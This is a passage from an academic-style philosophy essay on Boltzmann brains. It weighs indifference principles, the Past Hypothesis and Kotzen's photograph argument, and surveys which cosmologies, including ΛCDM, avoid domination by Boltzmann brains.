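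The two beliefs conflict, but they don't logically contradict each other. L contains 10 ordinary observers, so you could be one of them, and the axioms of probability allow you to have 95% credence that you are. The beliefs become incoherent together when you add indifference among duplicates, so Kotzen's conclusion needs that rule or something close to it.

Carroll objects that excluding the brains "seems like cheating". Neal's proposal selects observers by the data they have, whereas Srednicki and Hartle's distribution selects them by whether their apparent evidence of a low-entropy past is accurate, which none of them can check. Carroll also points out that a long-lived universe would contain intermediate cases. Some observers would live in a fluctuation the size of a galaxy and get most of the laws of physics right. Others would be fooled for a while, then correct their theories when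 the background radiation suddenly disappeared from their telescopes. It seems presumptuous to decide in advance that you couldn't be one of these observers.

The objection has some force, but it would also count against ordinary rejections of scepticism. When you dismiss the idea that a demon is deceiving you, you also rely on a fact you can't check. The Boltzmann brain case is supposed to differ because the cosmology itself predicts the deceived duplicates, but this matters only if their number should affect your credence.

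Elga argued in 2004 that it should. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the Moon when he learns that philosophers on Earth have created a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, with exactly his experiences. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and therefore has good reason to surrender. Avni supports the rule with the example of a shuffled deck of queens and kings. If you know that the queens vastly outnumber the kings, you should be confident that the face-down card in front of you is a queen. But somebody shuffled and dealt the cards, and Hartle and Srednicki object that no such random process assigned us our identities. Dr. Evil is a better example, because no such process assigned him his identity either, and 50% still seems right.

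In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes (2024) defends the rule for observers within a single possible world, but argues that how to apply it depends on your metaphysics. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all equally exist, and Builes thinks this view may lead to scepticism about the external world. Presentists hold that only present things exist. As Dogramaci and Schoenfield describe his proposal, a presentist can restrict the rule to observers who exist now. Since nearly all Boltzmann brains form long after the last ordinary observers have died, the rule would no longer require you to weigh one group against the other. This lets one reject Kotzen's conclusion while keeping some indifference, but it makes a question about cosmology depend on the metaphysics of time.

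### Whether your evidence breaks the tie

Dogramaci's 2020 paper argues that proportions stop mattering once you take all your evidence into account. If most residents of a town are under forty and Ann lives there, you should think she is probably under forty, unless you also know that she lives in its retirement home. Likewise, you learn from the same body of science that most minds like yours are Boltzmann brains and that you have a human body on an ancient Earth. Dogramaci accepts that his duplicates should reason in the same way, and writes that "I will be right, they will be wrong, and we'll all be rational."

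However, the brains seem to have the same evidence of living on Earth that you do, so your apparent address doesn't distinguish you from your duplicates the way Ann's address distinguishes her from most of the town.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield have a better reason for denying that you are a Boltzmann brain, which is that an orderly experience like yours is less likely for a brain than for an ordinary observer. If your prior odds of being a brain are low, your experience makes them even lower. So they think you could accept overwhelming evidence for a cosmology in which most observers are Boltzmann brains without becoming any more confident that you are one.

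Holding both beliefs need not be a mistake, because support doesn't always pass along a chain. The evidence supports the cosmology, and the cosmology makes it likelier that you are a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't follow that the evidence makes it likelier that you are one. Similarly, learning that a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it likelier that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it likelier that it landed on 3 or 4. Yet if it landed on 1 or 2, it certainly didn't land on 3 or 4.

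The likelihoods don't settle the dispute with Kotzen, though. Suppose a cosmology contains 10 ordinary observers, all with your experience, and 990,000 Boltzmann brains, of which 990 share it. Your experience is then 1,000 times likelier for an ordinary observer than for a brain. If the numbers of brains and ordinary observers fix your prior odds within this cosmology, you start at 99,000 to 1 in favour of being a brain. Your experience reduces this to 99 to 1, which is the ratio of brains to ordinary observers among those who share it. If you instead start at 100 to 1 against being a brain, you end up at 100,000 to 1 against. So to accept the cosmology and deny being a brain, you need a prior that doesn't depend on these numbers, and a defender of indifference won't grant you one.

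Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore also argue against indifference. If you somehow find out that you are ordinary, only the 50% and the 0.5% in the SSA row of the table are left, so your credence in L drops to about 1%. They prove a general result of this kind, assuming that if you are a brain, your random experiences can't make it more likely than not that brains dominate. Under that assumption, indifference implies that *no* evidence could make it more likely than not that the vast majority of observers with your evidence are brains, even supposing you are an ordinary observer whose telescopes work. They find this absurd, because such an observer should be able to look at the universe and believe what she sees.

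Their result is odd, and it resembles the conclusion about Jupiter, with "I am ordinary" in place of "I am human". Someone who accepts SIA can avoid it. In the SIA row, finding out that you are ordinary leaves L at 50%, where it began. But accepting SIA also means being 99% confident in L before looking through a telescope.

### Vats and simulations

Avni tests Dogramaci's view with a series of cases in which scientists put human brains in vats and feed them the experiences they would otherwise have had.

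1. At some age older than you are now, 90% of people go into vats. You should be 90% confident that this will happen to you.
2. The age is younger than you are now. You should be 90% confident that you are already in a vat.
3. The scientists do it at birth. You should be 90% confident that you have always been in a vat.
4. Boltzmann brains replace the brains in vats, and they outnumber ordinary observers by far more than nine to one. You should be nearly certain that you are a Boltzmann brain.

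Dogramaci seems committed to the second answer. He accepts that if you see an apple and then learn that you are in a drug trial where 90% of subjects hallucinate one, you should think you are probably hallucinating. Avni sees no relevant difference between each case and the next and challenges Dogramaci to find one.

One possible difference is that in the first three cases the scientists select people from a population you already belong to, whereas no process turns 99% of observers into Boltzmann brains. But we can remove the selection. Suppose the scientists leave every baby alone and grow nine copies of it in vats, each with the same experiences as the original. It still seems that you should be about 90% confident of being a copy, which is hard to explain without something like indifference. A more promising difference is that the vats supply orderly experiences by design, while Boltzmann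 brains get theirs at random. Dogramaci and Schoenfield could use this to resist the fourth step, but only with a prior that doesn't match the proportion of observers who are Boltzmann brains, and they would have to explain why proportions matter so much in the case of the copies.

In his simulation argument, Nick Bostrom also infers what we probably are from what most minds like ours are. He argues that most minds like ours are simulated, and so we probably are too, unless civilisations almost never become able to run vast numbers of simulated minds or almost never choose to. Builes notes that people have used the same indifference principle to argue for both conclusions. If indifference makes it incoherent to think that most of your duplicates are Boltzmann brains and you aren't, it is also incoherent to think that most of them are simulated and you aren't.

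But the two hypotheses affect your evidence differently. A simulated person may live for decades in a stable environment, remember things that happened in it, and do experiments that reliably reveal its regularities. She is wrong about what her world is made of, but her evidence about her surroundings can be good. A Boltzmann brain's apparent evidence is random. So believing that you are simulated need not destroy your reasons for believing it, and an orderly life isn't strong evidence against it. (The two hypotheses would be more alike if the simulator gave people false memories.) Dogramaci and Schoenfield leave open what the likelihoods are in the simulation case. They do accept Kotzen's example of a ticker tape that runs across your field of vision, telling you that you are in the Matrix and that rescuers are on their way. You would be far more likely to see that message if it were true.

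### Whether the brains are really your duplicates

Another response is to deny that Boltzmann brains share your evidence. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* points out that you have beliefs about Barack Obama because of causal contact with him, such as through news reports. A brain that formed by chance in deep space has had no such contact. Its neurons may be arranged exactly like yours, but on this view they aren't about Obama, so the brain lacks some of your evidence and you can exclude it from your reference class. One commenter replied that a Boltzmann brain following the same policy would exclude itself. The essay answers that such a brain couldn't follow the policy, because it can't think about Boltzmann brains.

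This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help you find out whether you are thinking about Obama or only seem to be. Even so, Builes concedes that the sceptical cases aren't compelling if your evidence includes facts about the world, such as that you have hands. When Carroll complains about facts nobody can check, he assumes that your evidence doesn't include facts about the world.

Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, goes further and suggests that the brains might not be conscious. The sceptical argument assumes that, given our laws of nature, a brain's internal state fixes what it experiences. If experience also depends on the brain's surroundings, physical duplicates of you in empty space may experience nothing. Saad recognises this isn't enough, because chance would also produce duplicates of people together with their surroundings. So he sketches a theory on which every experience depends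 directly on the state of the whole universe. This would protect cosmology from the problem, but it wouldn't vindicate Hartle and Srednicki, because brains that aren't conscious aren't observers, and you would no longer believe that most observers are Boltzmann brains.

The most radical proposal is that it makes no sense to ask which duplicate you are. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026) is a debate between a philosopher and a physicist about Müller's theory that you are a pattern of information that doesn't belong to any particular place in a physical world. On this theory, ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains both represent the pattern, and asking which one you are is a "category mistake", like asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

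You can still ask what you will experience next. Müller postulates that the most likely continuations are, roughly, those that a short computer program could generate from your present state. An ordinary next minute would continue the regularities in your memories, unlike the chaos awaiting a Boltzmann brain, so you should expect an ordinary minute however many Boltzmann brains there are. McQueen objects that your state must include information you aren't conscious of to explain why people wake from dreamless sleep. A Boltzmann brain's state might then contain signs of the surrounding chaos, which would make the brain's disintegration predictable. Müller replies that the chaos is almost entirely uncorrelated with the brain's state, so nothing in the brain could be used to predict it.

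The reply seems adequate for typical brains, but the theory is reassuring because it makes orderly futures probable as a law of nature. It also gives up the belief that Kotzen, Hartle and Srednicki are arguing about. On Müller's view, you can accept that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers and still expect an ordinary future, but you can't also believe that you are an ordinary observer.

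## The low-entropy past and the different kinds of cosmology

Kotzen also relies on the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. He thinks that if this claim is true, a photograph or memory probably records a real event, and that similar reasoning counts against his being a Boltzmann brain.

### Why the past needs a hypothesis

The laws governing particles are almost perfectly symmetric in time. If a cue ball can hit an eight ball, stop, and send it rolling, the reverse can also happen. So Boltzmann's reasoning about the future applies equally well to the past, which is a problem.

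Suppose a tray holds 100 coins, and every minute a machine picks one at random and tosses it again. The tray usually has about 50 heads, but at noon you find only 10, which is like finding a system with low entropy. You should expect about 28 heads by 1 p.m., as the number drifts back towards 50. But if the machine has been running forever and you know nothing else, you should also think there were about 28 heads at 11 a.m. The most likely explanation of the 10 heads is that the number had fallen by chance and you looked when it was at its lowest.

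Applied to the universe, this reasoning implies that entropy was higher yesterday and that our beliefs about the past are badly wrong. Dogramaci (2026) explains in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future* that this would mean there was never an ice age and the fossils in museums did not come from living dinosaurs.

The standard way to block this conclusion is to assume that the universe began with very low entropy, which David Albert named the Past Hypothesis in 2000. If you learned that somebody turned every coin to tails at 11:30, you would expect about 13 heads at noon, so 10 would be unsurprising, and the number would probably have been rising since 11:30. Similarly, a universe that starts with very low entropy can produce stars, planets, people and cameras while its entropy rises, so a photograph of a tree no longer has to be a freak accident. The philosopher Eddy Keming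 Chen reports the view that this hypothesis partly justifies our ordinary beliefs about the past.

### Kotzen's photograph

Kotzen's argument, in the paragraph that Avni quotes, has four steps.

1. Among all possible histories of the universe, a given photograph most likely formed by a random fluctuation.
2. Among histories with a low-entropy beginning, it was most likely caused by the event it shows.
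3. The same goes for me. Given a low-entropy beginning, I most likely came into existence in the way ordinary observers do.
4. So reasons to accept a cosmology that includes the Past Hypothesis "are also reasons to reject the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann Brain".

Avni objects that the second step doesn't follow from the Past Hypothesis. That step depends on whether random photographs outnumber genuine ones over the whole history of the universe, and a universe with an orderly start can still go on producing random ones for an extremely long time.

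For example, suppose people take 10 photographs of a tree while the universe is young, and that after everyone has died, one exact copy forms by chance every aeon. If the universe ends after 5 aeons, 10 of the 15 photographs are genuine. If it lasts 990 aeons, only 10 in 1,000 are. Without a low-entropy beginning, the share would be practically zero. The beginning raises it to 1%, which is still too low to justify trusting a photograph. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, make the same point about all our present data. If the universe eventually settles into a long-lasting equilibrium, chance will reproduce those data infinitely often, however orderly the beginning was.

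One possible reply is that we know roughly when we live. Nearly all the photographs that exist 14 billion years after the Big Bang are genuine, even if nearly all those that will ever exist are not. This reply works for a photograph in your hand if you already know the date. But it can't show that you are not a Boltzmann brain, because a brain that formed a trillion years from now could have the same beliefs about the date. The comparison between Kotzen and the photograph, which Avni accepts, seems to me to fail for this reason.

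A better reply restricts the argument to universes that end, or stop fluctuating, before many Boltzmann brains can form. The second and third steps are then correct. But the low-entropy beginning is no longer enough by itself, and Kotzen would need a reason to think that our universe is one of them.

### Whether the reasons for the Past Hypothesis are good ones

Kotzen says there are "powerful" reasons to accept a cosmology with a low-entropy beginning. A common one is that without it we couldn't trust our records, including those of the experiments that support physics. This is very close to the argument from cognitive instability. Kotzen thinks that argument isn't enough to rule out being a Boltzmann brain, so he could hardly consider this one enough to establish a low-entropy beginning.

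It also supports only a weaker claim than the Past Hypothesis. Wolpert and colleagues describe a "1000CE" hypothesis, on which the universe fluctuated down to its lowest entropy in the year 1000 and entropy has risen ever since. On this hypothesis, the Roman Empire never existed, but records of every experiment in the last thousand years are reliable, so believing the hypothesis doesn't undermine the physics behind it.

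The other common reason is that the Past Hypothesis explains so much of what we see. Dogramaci replies that explaining the evidence can't be enough, because rival hypotheses can predict it equally well. He is troubled by a rival from Chen called the "Boltzmann Bubble". On this hypothesis, the universe was in equilibrium and then underwent the smallest fluctuation that would give our surroundings the order and correlations that the Past Hypothesis predicts. For example, boxes with a left shoe tend to contain a right one, and spatulas turn up in kitchens more often than in bathtubs.

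If the two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, your preference has to come from your prior credences. The simplest prior treats all the microscopic arrangements compatible with a given description as equally likely, which favours the bubble hypothesis. You could favour the Past Hypothesis on the grounds that it is simpler, but Chen argues that the bubble hypothesis is no more complicated, even though he uses the Past Hypothesis to define it. (Something we pick out as "the cause of that noise" need not be more complicated than the noise.) Dogramaci concludes that, if the laws are symmetric in time, we have no principled justification for the Past Hypothesis that avoids scepticism about the future. He wonders whether the laws are asymmetric, but finds it odd to infer this from a dislike of scepticism.

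Dogramaci's argument doesn't imply that you are a Boltzmann brain. He allows that you can rule this out because your evidence includes facts like the fact that you have hands. Someone in a large enough bubble also has hands, but has false beliefs about dinosaurs. So you could have excellent reasons to think you aren't a Boltzmann brain and still have no good reason to accept the Past Hypothesis.

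Wolpert and colleagues ask which facts we are reasoning from. They model entropy as a random process that looks the same in both directions of time, like the number of heads on the tray. To work out what entropy to expect at other times, you have to specify what you know and when it was true. Specifying only the universe's entropy now gives you the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, while specifying only its entropy at the Big Bang gives you the Past Hypothesis. They argue that each choice leaves out data we consider reliable, and that we should use both facts.

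If the tray of coins was all tails at 11:30 and has 10 heads at noon, the number of heads probably rose fairly steadily. But if it was all tails at 7 a.m., you would expect about 47 heads by noon, so finding only 10 suggests that the number climbed to around 30 and then fell. Similarly, Wolpert and colleagues find that, for some values of the two entropies, entropy would have been falling in the very recent past, even though it rose over the longer run.

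This doesn't settle whether we are Boltzmann brains, and Wolpert and colleagues take no side. We know about the entropy of the early universe only from astronomical records, which we have to assume are reliable. Wolpert and colleagues think the second law is perhaps our only reason to assume this, but the second law is part of what we were trying to establish.

### Whether Kotzen denies that we are typical

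Kotzen set out to refute Hartle and Srednicki, and the pair of beliefs he calls incoherent is what someone who denies that we are typical wants to hold. Maggiani nevertheless lists him with Hartle and Srednicki among the people who deny that we are typical. Avni also takes the photograph argument to be an attack on Typicality, Avni's own premise that you should be nearly certain you are a Boltzmann brain if you suppose that most observers are.

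I think Avni and Maggiani have probably misclassified Kotzen. His conclusion about coherence requires indifference among duplicates or something close to it, so on their reading he would be rejecting a principle he relies on elsewhere in the same chapter. In *Bracketing and Boltzmann brains*, Elga connects him with a rule about shared evidence that also treats you as typical. Saad cites him in connection with the objection that, if Boltzmann brains dominated, we should expect our experiences to be disordered.

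The photograph argument is compatible with typicality if Kotzen means that the Past Hypothesis makes it less likely that Boltzmann brains dominate. Suppose you treat yourself as a typical observer and give 40% credence to an eternal equilibrium, 50% to a short-lived universe with a low-entropy beginning, and 10% to a universe with a low-entropy beginning that fluctuates forever. Boltzmann brains dominate the first and third, so your credence in being one is about 50%. If you then become certain of the Past Hypothesis, you can rule out the eternal equilibrium. Your credence in the short-lived universe rises to about 83%, and your credence in the endless one rises to about 17%, which is also your new credence in being a Boltzmann brain.

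This reading makes Kotzen consistent, but his argument is then only as strong as the case for a short-lived universe. If you started with 10% credence in the short-lived universe and 50% in the endless one, accepting the Past Hypothesis would lower your credence in being a Boltzmann brain only from 90% to 83%. His wording, that ordinary processes are the "most likely" origin given a low-entropy beginning, fits the earlier numbers but not these. Avni's objection is still good against anyone who thinks the Past Hypothesis is enough whatever happens later.

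### Four kinds of cosmology

Kotzen's third aim was to survey the problems that Boltzmann brains pose for several kinds of cosmology. The division into kinds below is a reconstruction and may not match his. It assumes indifference among duplicates.

| Cosmology | Do Boltzmann brains dominate? | Is the evidence for it undermined? |
|---|---|---|
| Eternal equilibrium with no special beginning | Yes | Yes |
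| Low-entropy beginning and a short life | No | No |
| Low-entropy beginning followed by endless fluctuation | Yes | Yes |
| Multiverse with infinitely many observers of both kinds | It depends how you count them | Only if the counting rule makes Boltzmann brains dominate |

Rejecting indifference wouldn't help much with a universe in eternal equilibrium. Even if you assumed that you live in one of the rare fluctuations large enough to contain galaxies, each new patch of orderly sky would be a further coincidence, as Feynman pointed out. Rejecting indifference helps much more with an endless universe that had a low-entropy beginning. That universe contains a period when ordinary observers look through working telescopes, and the question is whether you may assume that you live in that period.

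Maggiani cites estimates that a single Boltzmann brain would take 10^(10^66) or 10^(10^69) years to form, so a universe could last a trillion trillion years and still have a "short" life in this sense.

The infinite multiverse has a different problem. It contains infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many brains, so there is no simple fact about which are in the majority. Similarly, half of the whole numbers are even if you count them in the usual order. But if you list one odd number, then 999 even ones, and keep repeating the pattern, you never run out of either, and 99.9% of the numbers in the list are even. Cosmologists therefore need a rule for counting, called a measure, and Wolpert and colleagues note that the Boltzmann brain problem is highly sensitive to the choice. Choosing a measure because it gets rid of the brains amounts to ruling them out in advance, much as Carroll's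 near-zero prior does.

### Where ΛCDM belongs

Taken at face value, ΛCDM describes a universe that begins with low entropy and then fluctuates forever. Several possibilities would move it into a safer category.

One possibility is that empty space is unstable. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form somewhere by quantum tunnelling, spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, Carroll (2013) introduced a paper in which he and Kimberly Boddy asked whether the Higgs boson could prevent Boltzmann brains through such a decay.

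The decay would have to be fast, because the space between the bubbles is expanding exponentially. If bubbles destroyed half of space in the time it took the rest to grow twentyfold, there would be ten times as much intact space, and brains could go on forming in it forever. Maggiani reports Page's estimate that our universe would have to decay within 20 billion years for vacuum decay to solve the problem. This is a remarkable prediction to draw from a worry about deceived observers, and it gives some idea of what a solution from physics might require us to accept.

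Another possibility is that the vacuum is stable but nothing happens in it. Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that the quantum state of de Sitter space settles down until it no longer changes at all. On this view, the "fluctuations" physicists describe in such a state are the range of results that a measuring device would find. Since empty space contains no device, no brain ever forms. The argument requires the universe to have infinitely many possible quantum states, because with a finite number it would eventually return to earlier ones. It also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka argue in *A Brain Puzzle for Modern Cosmology* that Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, also avoids Boltzmann brains.

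Finally, dark energy might not be constant. If its density increases, the expansion could speed up until it tears apart galaxies, atoms and then spacetime in a Big Rip. If dark energy weakens enough, or begins to attract, the universe could collapse in a Big Crunch. Either would end the universe long before many Boltzmann brains could form.

Astronomers can test whether dark energy has changed so far, but the result wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Dark energy that had weakened for billions of years could still level off at some positive value, and the universe would then approach de Sitter space. If dark energy had been constant so far, we would learn very little from that about the next 10^(10^66) years. Pittard notes that some cosmologists already think ΛCDM needs a fundamental rethink.

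Maggiani thinks we needn't wait to find out which of these possibilities is correct. He proposes treating ΛCDM as an effective theory, one we should trust only within a certain range. Physicists can describe a solid as continuous, for example, but that description fails at around a tenth of a nanometre, the scale of atoms. Similarly, we could trust ΛCDM about the past and the near future without believing what it implies about times extremely remote from any observation. Some deeper theory would describe those times, perhaps one with vacuum decay or changing dark energy.

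Maggiani avoids Kotzen's objection to Carroll because he doesn't infer a low prior from instability. He assigns a modest prior to the claim that ΛCDM holds at all times, as he would to any specific scientific theory, and argues that the evidence can't raise it much. Astronomers can still confirm ΛCDM within its proper range.

The comparison with solids is weaker than it looks, though. The continuous description of a solid gives infinite answers if you apply it at short enough distances, and we know independently that solids are made of atoms. The equations of ΛCDM have no comparable problem at late times. We lose our justification for believing them, but a theory can be true even if we have no justification for believing it. Maggiani also concedes that even if each theory with too many Boltzmann brains has a low prior, all of them together might not. To dismiss the whole group, he says, we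 need the sort of assumption that philosophers have always used against scepticism.
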